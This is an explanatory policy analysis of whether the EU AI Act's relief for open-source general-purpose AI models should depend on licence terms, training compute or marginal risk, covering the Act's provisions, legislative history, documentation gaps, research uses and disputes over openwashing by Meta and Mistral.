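# Should EU relief for open-source AI models depend on licence, training compute or marginal risk?

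## What relief do open-source models get in the EU, and what are the three possible tests?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one of its chapters sets out the obligations of developers who put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the numbers set during training. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever its licence terms.

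Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act exempt some developers who publish their models' weights from part of the paperwork that other developers must do. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and meet a few further conditions. The exemption does not apply once a model counts as posing systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale risk of a kind that only the most advanced models bring.

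Developers, safety advocates and critics of restrictive licences disagree about who should get the relief. Three possible tests are the terms of the licence, the amount of computation used in training, and marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technology.

### What providers owe, and what open-source providers are spared

The duties fall on a model's provider, meaning the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes providers based outside the EU and those that give a model away as part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading weights to a public repository as placing a model on the market. As a rule of thumb, the Commission, which enforces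 this chapter through its AI Office, treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Some models that fall short of these criteria are still general-purpose, and some that meet them are not, such as a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

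People who modify an open model mostly avoid these duties too. The Commission treats them as new providers only if they change the model significantly, and its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Article 53 requires providers to prepare two sets of documents. The first is technical documentation on the model, which the provider must keep and give to the AI Office on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it includes the architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumption. The second is for downstream providers, the firms that build the model into their own AI systems, and the provider must offer it to them without waiting for a request. It covers the model's intended tasks, inputs and outputs, training data and the technical requirements for integration. Downstream firms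 need it partly to meet their own obligations under the Act.

The same article requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' declared reservations, and to publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the market.

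| Duty | Provider without relief, no systemic risk | Provider with open-source relief | Provider of a systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative (providers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
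| Safety duties under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for this arrangement. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a developer who has published the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been transparent, so requiring it to document the same things again would achieve little. The European Commission still requires a copyright policy and a training summary because a reader can learn little from the weights about which texts or images went into training, or whether the developer respected copyright.

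This reasoning applies less well to the exemption from appointing an authorised representative, because publishing a model's weights does not give the AI Office a contact. Providers with relief must still cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), because the exception in Article 53(2) covers only the two sets of documents.

### How a model qualifies today

First, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that withholds any of these rights, for instance by limiting use to research, does not count as free and open-source under the Act.

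The developer must also not charge for any of the four rights, directly or through indirect means such as a compulsory support contract.

The developer must also publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on usage, all in a form clear enough for people to exercise the rights that the licence gives them. The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means for building it into a system. Training data is not on the list, so a developer can keep it private and still qualify, provided it publishes the summary of that data.

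Last, the model must not be classed as posing systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is in that class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To limit case-by-case measurement, Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

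In short:

**Relief = four licence rights AND no charge AND published weights and information AND no systemic-risk classification**

The present test therefore already combines two of the three candidates, licence and compute. The conditions on licence, payment and publication concern how a developer releases a model. The systemic-risk condition concerns what the model can do, but in practice it relies on compute, because the compute threshold is the only part a developer can check with a calculation. A developer with a qualifying licence and a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP gets no relief unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption of systemic risk is wrong.

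Marginal risk has no formal role in these rules. High-impact capabilities are measured against the frontier, meaning the most advanced models, whether or not the public can obtain them, while marginal risk would be measured against what people can already obtain. If one frontier model is already free to download, a second developer's release of an equally capable model may add very little risk, but matching the frontier is enough for classification. If the best models are all kept behind company servers with filters, a model a year behind them whose weights are published could escape classification and still give people something they did not have before.

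Article 52(2) comes closest to allowing a marginal-risk argument. Under it, a provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission explains how to argue that a model's capabilities are below those of the most advanced models, but rejects the argument that a provider's own mitigations have removed the risk. Its guidelines do not cover whether a provider could point to what is already available elsewhere.

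### Three decision rules

The **licence rule** would grant relief if the licence gives everyone the four rights and the developer has published what people need to exercise them. The AI Office would need the licence text, the payment terms and the files, all of which the provider supplies by releasing the model. A competitor or a journalist can check these as easily as an official can. Some licences are still hard to interpret, for example when a clause against dangerous uses might take away the right of use. A developer can choose a licence the day before release, so the AI Office cannot know during training whether the model will qualify. Officials also cannot learn from the licence what the model can do.

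The **compute rule** would grant relief if a model's cumulative training compute stays at or below a fixed limit. The AI Office would need only one figure, and it could get it early, because developers allocate computing resources before a large training run begins and can estimate the total in advance. The Act relies on such estimates when it requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. The total can still rise afterwards, since further training by the same provider counts towards it, even after release.

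The weakness of a compute test is that it relies on a figure from the provider, which holds the records. The European Commission accepts a good-faith estimate within a 30% margin of error. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Their complaint is about enforcement and does not show that any provider has misreported, but the reliability of a compute rule does depend on how well providers' figures are audited.

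**The marginal-risk rule.** Grant relief if the release adds no more than an acceptable amount of risk to what people can already do. The AI Office would need to know four things:

- what the model can do in the hands of someone who has altered it;
- what the same person could do without it, using existing models, search engines or textbooks;
- how much harm the difference could cause;
- how much added harm is acceptable, which is a political judgement and not a measurement.

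The provider can test its own model once it exists, and before then can offer a forecast. It cannot supply the baseline alone, because the baseline depends on other developers' models and on expert knowledge of fields such as biology or computer security. That evidence would have to come from the AI Office, outside evaluators or researchers. In 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that the supply of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. The baseline also changes as other developers release models. A model that adds considerable risk in March may add almost none in September if someone else has published a stronger one, and a regulator would then have to decide whether to grant relief.

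Neither the compute rule nor the marginal-risk rule requires a model to be open. Under the compute rule alone, a small closed model that a company sells through its own website would get the same relief as a small open one. Either rule would need an added condition about publication to keep the relief limited to open source, so the choice is partly about which conditions to combine.

### Paperwork and safety duties are separate questions

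"An exemption for open source" can mean two quite different things, and people arguing about the Act often slide from one to the other.

The open-source exceptions give relief from documentation duties. They do not cover the further duties that Article 55 places on providers of systemic-risk models. These providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties apply to every developer above the systemic-risk line and to none below it, whatever the licence.

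The confusion is understandable, because when an open model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider loses the documentation relief and takes on the safety duties at the same time. A developer who objects to the threshold may object to the documentation, the testing or both, while its defenders are usually thinking of the testing.

The regulator needs different evidence for the two questions. To decide who should be spared documentation, it mainly has to ask whether the people who need the information can already find it, while for safety duties it has to ask whether the model could do large-scale harm.

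The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the AI Office wrongly spares a developer the paperwork, a downstream firm may struggle to understand the model it is building on. But the firm can study the weights or choose another model, and the Commission can still request information under Article 91. If a developer wrongly escapes the safety duties, the model's weights may go online without anyone having tested it for dangerous capabilities. The Commission can request a recall from the market under Article 93, but that would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A test that is good enough for deciding who is spared the paperwork may therefore be far too loose for deciding who is spared the safety duties.

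### The law in December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described this change as the end of the grace period. The Commission may now demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The maximum fine for a small developer that wrongly believes it qualifies for relief is therefore far out of proportion to its size, though the Commission promises a proportionate approach. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

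Early enforcement has been about safety. Uuk reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. The questions cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' response, not claims to open-source relief.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the relief. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces Articles 51, 53 and 55 as consolidated on that date, still contains the open-source exception and the 10^25 presumption. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose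 models.

The Omnibus did remove a Commission power in a neighbouring provision, Article 56(6). Providers can demonstrate compliance by using a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, and the old article let the Commission make such a code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act. The passage on that power in the 2025 guidelines is now out of date.

The guidelines matter a great deal for open-source relief because the Act gives little detail on what counts as a free licence or as charging. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who departs from them can expect to have to justify doing so. The Commission has also committed to reviewing them when experience, technology or the market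 requires it.

Whether it has already done so is slightly unclear. A law-firm update on Mondaq refers to guidelines on general-purpose AI published on 18 July 2026, but the known guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, so the year is most likely a mistake. The Commission did publish other guidelines in July 2026, but according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*, those deal with telling people when they are talking to an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. A revision exactly a year later is possible, but the Mondaq date is poor evidence for one, and the 2025 text remains the one to work from.

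## Why do open-weight developers and researchers say openness earns relief?

### How the relief came into the Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act regulated high-risk AI systems, so someone who published a model had no duties unless the model became part of such a system. The Council of member-state governments and the European Parliament, which had to agree on the law, both went further. The Council's draft covered "general purpose AI systems" and could apply to open-source releases. The Parliament's draft added an Article 28b on foundation models, its term for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. It also exempted open-source components but excluded foundation models from the exemption.

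In July 2023 six organisations responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. GitHub and Hugging Face run platforms where developers share code and models. EleutherAI and LAION are non-profit groups that release models and datasets, Creative Commons writes open licences, and Open Future is a think tank. In an announcement under the same title, Open Future (2023) said the paper was a response to the Parliament's foundation-model rules and was aimed at the trilogue, where Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a final text. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat upstream open-source projects as if they were commercial products.

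The paper made five requests. Negotiators should define "AI component", a term the Parliament had used without explaining it. They should make clear that developing open-source components together and posting them on public repositories does not bring developers under the Act. The AI Office should work with open-source developers. Researchers should be free to run limited tests in real-world conditions, for example through public demos. The duties on foundation models should be proportionate to how people develop and use them.

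The last request is most like the current relief. The six organisations wanted a lower tier of duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or above a threshold that the AI Office would set and revisit.

The final Act also has two tiers and a threshold, but it divides the duties differently and spares open-source developers more paperwork than the six organisations had asked for. Article 53(2), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts qualifying open-source providers from technical documentation, which the organisations had been willing to accept for everyone. The last paragraph of *Article 54* also exempts them from appointing an authorised representative, which the organisations' paper never mentioned.

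They got less on scope. Under the Parliament's draft recitals, hosting a component on an open repository did not count as making it available on the market, and the paper proposed building on that. Under the narrower final wording, on the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, putting a component on an open repository does not in itself count as charging for it. A developer who uploads a model in the course of a commercial activity still places it on the market.

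The line between commercial and non-commercial activity is unsettled. In *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), Osborne, Gahntz, Kaffee and other researchers at Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation expect it to be decided case by case. They cite the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which occasional supply by a charity or hobbyist is normally not commercial.

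It is hard to say how far the paper influenced the result. Some of the content of recital 103, such as the special treatment of transactions between microenterprises, was already in the Parliament's draft before the six organisations wrote the paper.

### Does publishing a model replace the documents?

One of the two reasons recital 102 gives for the relief is that what the developer has already published can stand in for the documents it would otherwise have to provide (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102*). Osborne and colleagues say the waived duties would be "redundant or impractical" for openly shared models.

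Whether the documents are impractical depends on the developer, but anyone can check whether they are redundant, because the Act lists their minimum contents. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the list for documents meant for the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page has the list for those meant for downstream providers. The table compares both lists with what a developer must publish to qualify for relief.

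| Required information | Annex | Can an outsider get it from a qualifying release? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats | XI and XII | Yes |
| Licence, release date, distribution method, any acceptable use policy | XI and XII | Yes |
| Tools and instructions for building the model into a system | XI and XII | Yes |
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | XI and XII | Mostly, from the usage information |
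| Maximum input size, software versions, interaction with other hardware and software | XII | Mostly, by reading the files or trying the model |
| Type, provenance and curation of training, testing and validation data | XI and XII | Partly, from the public training summary |
| Number of data points, selection methods, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | XI | Mostly not |
| Training methods, main design choices and the reasons for them | XI | No |
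| Training compute and training time | XI | No |
| Energy consumption | XI | No |

A developer can volunteer any of the missing items, and some do, but the relief does not depend on it.

The substitution argument works well for downstream firms, because almost everything in Annex XII except the data is either in the release or easy to find out by running the model. The argument is weaker for Annex XI, because the AI Office's file under that annex is largely about how the developer made the model, and finished weights contain little direct evidence of that.

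The most awkward gap is training compute, which the European Commission's guidelines describe as typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but only the developer knows for certain how much data it was trained on. Suppose two developers each publish a model with 7 billion parameters, one trained on 1 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the other on 15 trillion. The second model took about fifteen times the compute, but its weights take up no more space than the first's.

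Relief depends on the 10^25 FLOP threshold, yet a provider with relief need not document its training compute. The provider has to calculate the figure to know whether it must notify the Commission, but below the threshold it has no duty to keep a file that would let an official check the calculation. Energy use tends to go undocumented too, since Annex XI lets providers estimate it from compute.

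Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider's technical documentation to include evaluation results, but Annex XI requires a detailed account of evaluations only from providers of systemic-risk models. A developer with relief can keep its internal results private. Open weights may still be more useful than this documentation, because outsiders can run new tests instead of relying on the developer's own. EleutherAI and its co-signatories say that researchers with direct access to models and evaluation software have cleared up misunderstandings about published performance figures, which they could not have done with a closed service.

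The same organisations also make one of the better arguments against treating weights as sufficient. They wrote in 2023 that understanding how an AI system works in practice requires knowing how its developers trained it, whereas source code is usually enough to explain what conventional software does. They also wanted developers to disclose where the training data came from, what it contained and how they had processed it. A developer can qualify under the Act while publishing much less.

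The lawmakers accepted part of this point when they kept the copyright policy and the training summary compulsory. They did so because an open release may reveal little about data or copyright compliance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page. That reason is sound, but it applies equally to training methods, compute and energy use, which an open release may not reveal either, and the Act requires only the information that matters to copyright holders.

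Even on data, the public summary only partly replaces a technical file under Annex XI. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* gives the summary's purpose as transparency about training data, including copyrighted text. Osborne and colleagues explain that developers must fully disclose publicly available datasets, but can describe private ones in general terms and say little about licensed data. The summary is a plain narrative for the public, whereas the technical file would also have to cover the number of data points and the methods used to detect bias.

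A better defence of the exemption is that the two kinds of transparency serve different people. A closed provider's technical file goes to the AI Office, and only on request. Researchers, competitors and the public never see it. They can examine an open model directly, so they can learn far more from it, even without a file, than from a closed model with a complete one. If the aim is for more people to understand AI models, giving up the file in exchange for openness looks reasonable.

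Relief leaves the AI Office with less information. The office can test published weights like anyone else, and the Commission can demand information under Article 91. But without the Article 53(1)(a) duty to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, a small team asked about a training run two years later may have lost the logs or the people who remember it. This may hardly matter for a low-risk model, but it would matter more if officials later suspected that the model was more capable than its developer had claimed.

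### What research needs from an open model

The other justification in recital 102 is that open models contribute to research and growth. The examples in the 2023 paper support the claim about research, but the researchers in them needed very different things.

Some projects needed only a model's weights, although disclosure of its training data might have helped. Developers outside EleutherAI fine-tuned its English-language models, training them further on a smaller dataset, to work in Spanish and German. Others adapted BLOOM, the BigScience project's multilingual model, to languages its makers had not covered. Access to weights also encouraged work on cheaper training methods such as LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

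Research on why models behave as they do needed more than the final weights. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, for each of the 16 language models in its Pythia suite. Researchers can use these to follow a model through training. They can also compare larger and smaller models, because all 16 share an architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. This lets them study how far models reproduce passages from their training data and how bias in the data affects what they write. With only the final weights, researchers would see just the end of each model's training and have no reliable way to link the result to particular texts.

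An investigation of the Lensa app, which turns users' photos into stylised portraits, depended even more on data. Reporting had shown that the app produced sexualised images of women. It ran on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of images and captions. A reporter used a search tool for that dataset and found training images that encouraged the behaviour. With only the weights, the reporter could have reproduced the problem but not found its source. Later researchers used the same dataset to study whether increasing its size makes such problems worse.

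BigScience released BLOOM with a search engine for the training data, so that users could look for private information or check whether the data included test questions, which would inflate the model's scores.

| Research use | Weights | Training data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model to a new language | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cheaper fine-tuning methods | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
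| Checking published performance figures | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Tracing harmful images in Lensa to their source | Helpful | Needed | Not needed |
| Following memorisation and bias through training (Pythia) | Needed | Needed | Needed |

These examples are all from 2023 or earlier, and the organisations that chose them were campaigning for lighter rules. They still show that open releases have supported research that closed services would have made difficult. But the cases that reveal most about a model's behaviour come from developers who released far more than the Act demands. A company that publishes its weights and keeps its data and checkpoints private gets exactly the same relief as a developer who publishes everything. If research value is the reason for the relief, the conditions are too easy to meet. (How to measure degrees of openness is a question for the discussion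 of licences.)

The argument that sparing developers documentation helps research also assumes that the documentation would otherwise stop some of them from releasing their models. The 2023 paper gives reasons to fear this but cites no project that abandoned a release because of paperwork, which is understandable, since the rules did not yet exist.

### What the spared paperwork costs

The organisations' complaints about cost were about the Parliament's Article 28b, which required much more than the final law. It called for a quality management system, and volunteer projects typically lack the money and legally trained staff for one. It also referred to independent auditors, which the organisations thought might mean paid specialists. Developers would have had to measure and log the resources used in training, but open projects often borrow time on someone else's computing cluster, and only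 the cluster's operator can measure its consumption accurately. They would also have had to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI was a volunteer group with no legal entity for almost three years, and it is not obvious who in such a group would be responsible for keeping the documents.

Article 53 requires neither a quality management system nor an auditor. If the relief disappeared, the other two problems would remain in milder form. Annex XI requires figures for compute and energy, though it accepts an estimate for energy. Under the code of practice, providers keep their documentation for ten years after placing a model on the market. A provider outside the EU would also need an authorised representative. This may well be the hardest requirement for a small foreign non-profit, which would have to find someone in the EU willing to accept a formal mandate and then maintain the arrangement.

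A university may not need the relief. The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission also says in its guidelines that, after a public consultation, it changed the compute figure it uses to identify general-purpose models. It did so because its earlier examples had included several small models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, and it decided that these were not representative of what the Act should cover. A project like Pythia would have a good argument that it had no obligations under the Act, with or without Article 53(2). The relief matters more to a start-up that gives away a model to attract customers, or to a non-profit that publishes regularly enough to look like a business.

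The 2023 paper lists obstacles without estimating their cost, so the best available guide to what such a developer would save is the work involved. The code of practice has a single Model Documentation Form that covers both sets of documents, and Annex XI requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can write a shorter file. Some of the questions are trivial. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, notes that after lobbying by open-source advocates, a draft of the code allowed "none exists" as an answer to the question about an acceptable use policy.

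Good open-source projects already do much of this work. In the 2023 paper, EleutherAI and its co-signatories called detailed documentation necessary for any successful open-source project, because newcomers cannot contribute to something they do not understand. That fits with their willingness to accept technical documentation as a baseline duty, and it weakens the case for exempting developers from it. A project that already publishes a thorough model card, which describes a model's design, uses and limits, can copy most of the answers into the form.

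The duties that remain may be more work than the ones that went. Osborne and colleagues set out what the code of practice expects on copyright:

- a written policy, which the developer must actually implement;
- web crawlers that respect machine-readable objections from rights holders;
- safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected material;
- a contact point for complaints.

The training summary comes on top of this, and a developer who keeps training a released model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is substantial. To write it, the developer has to find out where its data came from, which is already a large part of the work for the data section of Annex XI. The extra saving from the relief is therefore probably modest for an organised company, but it could be larger for a loose collaboration, mainly because of the record-keeping and the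 representative.

Article 53(2) sets no limit on size or turnover, so a multinational with a compliance department qualifies for the relief on the same terms as a four-person company. A small start-up that sells access to a closed model gets no relief, even if the paperwork takes up a much larger share of its time. If the purpose were to reduce the burden on those least able to bear it, size would be a better condition than openness. Supporters can correctly answer that a large company's open model is as useful to its users as a small company's, but that argument defends the relief as a reward for publishing and has little to do with the burden of paperwork.

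One could also argue that removing even a modest burden is worthwhile if the lost information has little value. This is convincing for Annex XII, but for Annex XI it depends on how often the AI Office would use the files, and the office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. Some open-science developers object more strongly to the compute threshold, but that objection concerns where the relief ends.

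### Competition and dependence

The economic case is that few European firms have the money and computing power to build a large model from scratch, while adapting someone else's costs a fraction as much. A company that can download a capable model can compete on what it adds, such as knowledge of an industry or a language, and can switch to a better model if one appears. Each firm that publishes weights gives such companies another supplier to choose from.

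A paper by EleutherAI and its co-signatories argued that openness gave the EU another path to competitiveness. BigScience brought together more than 1,200 researchers and trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. European institutions and independent developers released models in Spanish, Basque, French and the Nordic languages while most commercial models focused on English. The paper also cited an estimate that open-source software adds €65–95 billion a year to EU GDP.

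The software figure is the weakest part of this argument. Most open-source software costs far less to produce than a large model, so the estimate cannot be applied to models, let alone to an exemption from two sets of documents. The paper also counted the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub and found that nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and start-ups, and only two to large technology companies. This is good evidence of who writes open-source AI code, but weaker evidence of who can afford to train a general-purpose model, because many popular projects are tools for running or adapting models trained by others.

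Models for less widely spoken languages are a more persuasive example. A company with global customers has little reason to prioritise Basque, and public or non-profit developers have filled such gaps. Open weights also protect a European firm from a supplier's decisions. The firm can run the model on its own machines, keep confidential data in-house, and continue using its copy if the developer raises its prices or closes down.

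Sovereignty is harder to claim, because a European firm that builds on an American or Chinese open model depends on that developer for the next version, and the developer may stop publishing or change the licence. The firm can keep using the old model, though its value declines as the field moves on. Keeping it gives the firm useful time to find an alternative, but fine-tuning does not provide the training data, computing capacity or experienced staff the firm would need to build one.

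The relief does not favour European developers either. It applies wherever the provider is based, which may benefit European users, because the best available open model may come from elsewhere. But a European company that sells access to a model it trained competes with free foreign models whose developers are exempt from documentation it has to produce. The exemption from appointing an authorised representative cannot help European developers.

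## Do restrictively licensed models get relief meant for open source?

Some of the best-known open-weight models have licences that limit who may use them, or for what. Their developers often call them open source anyway. Critics call this openwashing, a term that also covers calling a model open source while withholding what people expect an open release to include.

The word covers two complaints. One is that a licence withholds rights from some users, as Meta's does for its Llama models. The other is that a developer publishes very little about how it made its models, as with the French company Mistral AI, even though it gives everyone the rights. The Commission's reading of the Act addresses the first complaint but mostly not the second.

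### What the label is worth

A developer that calls its model open source gains goodwill regardless of how the law treats it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, report that when Meta launched Llama 2 and Llama 3, almost all news outlets repeated its description of them as open source. They argue that this attention makes it harder for smaller and more open projects to find funding.

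The AI Act added a legal benefit for open-source models by exempting their developers from preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative. The Act does not refer to any existing list of open-source licences. It names four rights that a licence must give, but does not settle how many conditions a developer can attach to them. Developers with almost-free licences therefore had a reason to argue that theirs were free enough. Commenting on a draft of the Act, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that a definition based on licences would give corporate lobbyists a single point to attack.

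Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, describes a theory that the Act explains why Meta insists on calling Llama open source. It is doubtful that this was the original motive, because Meta was already calling Llama 2 open source in July 2023, when the Parliament's draft still denied foundation models any open-source exemption. The relief may have given Meta a reason to keep using the term, but that is a guess.

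Whether a company gets relief depends on the model's licence and published files, not on the company's press releases. A company can advertise a restricted model as open source and still write every document the Act requires, so this kind of openwashing does not prove that it has avoided a duty.

### How open are models that call themselves open?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for generative AI systems that their makers described as open or open source. They assessed 40 text generators and 6 image generators, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points. They used only what the makers had published.

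For text generators they checked 14 dimensions in three groups:

- **Availability:** source code, training data, weights, the data used to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, and the fine-tuned weights.
- **Documentation:** documentation of the code, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a datasheet on how the developer collected the data.
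- **Access:** a software package, an interface through which other programs can use the model, and the licence.

Each dimension scored 1 if open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed, and all dimensions had equal weight. Anyone could propose a score with a link to evidence, and an expert reviewed each proposal before publication. For image generators, the researchers replaced the two fine-tuning dimensions with watermarking and prompt filtering.

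They illustrated the method with two models whose makers both claimed to be open source. BloomZ is the chat version of BLOOM.

| | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code for training, fine-tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Training data | Described in detail | "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Weights | Freely available | Available after a consent form |
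| Fine-tuning data | Named and documented | More than a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Peer-reviewed papers | Several | None known |
| Datasheet | Yes | No |

Only a few systems came close to full openness, among them BloomZ, OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, and AmberChat from the LLM360 project. Roughly the bottom third shared their weights and little else. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral ranked low, and most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data. Stable Diffusion was the only image generator that stood out as open.

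The study found that the most common licences among the text generators were ordinary open-source ones such as Apache 2.0, which do not restrict use. This matters more for the Act than the study's more prominent findings, because many developers who disclosed little about their models would have passed a test based on the licence. The researchers feared this result and argued that classifying models by a single feature, such as the licence or the availability of weights, is among the most effective tools for openwashing. They preferred a graded score.

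The scores weight all fourteen dimensions equally, so a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the complete training data, although the data is far more useful to someone investigating a model. The licence is only one of those dimensions, so a model that bans all commercial use could still score very well. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that other weights are possible and that their assessment of training data is fairly superficial. Even the most open developers in the survey described their data without sharing it directly.

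### The index since 2025

In February 2025 the researchers turned their survey into the European Open Source AI Index, a public website that they still update. It keeps the survey's basic approach and adds guides and comparisons (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). By late August 2026 its main list had grown to about 120 entries.

The European Open Source AI Index has become stricter about licences. The 2024 study gave full marks to Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which permit most uses but ban harmful ones. The current criterion, set out in the index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, requires licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The licences must also cover the data and training code.

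Mistral 3 shows that a company can release models under a free licence while disclosing very little about them. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) announced four models under Apache 2.0 and described this as open-sourcing them. The largest, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters. On the same day, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of openwashing. He accepted that the release filled a gap for powerful European models and helped organisations keep control of their data. But he objected that Mistral had kept the training data secret, which in his view makes proper evaluation and compliance testing impossible. He contrasted the release with Apertus, a Swiss model that comes with far more information about its data.

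The European Open Source AI Index entry from April 2026 supports the factual part of his complaint. It records available weights and an Apache 2.0 licence, but no information on training data, no training code and no paper. However, the entry's link to Mistral's model card leads to a model from another company, MiniMax, and an earlier version cited documents for Mistral's much older 7B model. These mistakes do not show that Mistral published its data, but an official should check the original files before relying on the index.

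The entry also has no information on the public training summary. Mistral released the model after 2 August 2025, so it had to publish a summary immediately, whether or not it qualified for relief. Mistral may not have published one, or the index's contributors may not have found it or may have thought it too thin to count.

In the August 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open, Mistral Large 3 comes below Llama 4 and Google's Gemma, even though its licence is much freer than theirs. The gap is probably small.

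### The Open Source AI Definition and the letter from Parliament

The Open Source Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 to try to settle what "open source" means for AI. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the training code. It must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it need not release the data itself.

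That compromise drew objections from both sides. According to a headline on the European Open Source AI Index website, open-source generative AI must include full access to training data sources. People who take this view consider the data as much the source of a model as the code. A description of the data may help someone build a similar model, but it would not have let a reporter trace the Lensa app's sexualised portraits to images in the training data.

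Meta, however, rejected the definition as too restrictive. Developers have practical reasons to disclose less than the definition demands. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who favour full disclosure, acknowledge that documenting a complex system takes serious effort and that revealing data can expose a company to commercial and legal risks. They also accept that some datasets, such as those that may contain images of child abuse, need to be examined in private before release. These reasons for keeping data private do not explain why a company should also limit what people may do with the weights.

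The Open Source Initiative focused on those limits in its campaign against Llama. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it accused Meta of trying to redefine "open source" for its own benefit.

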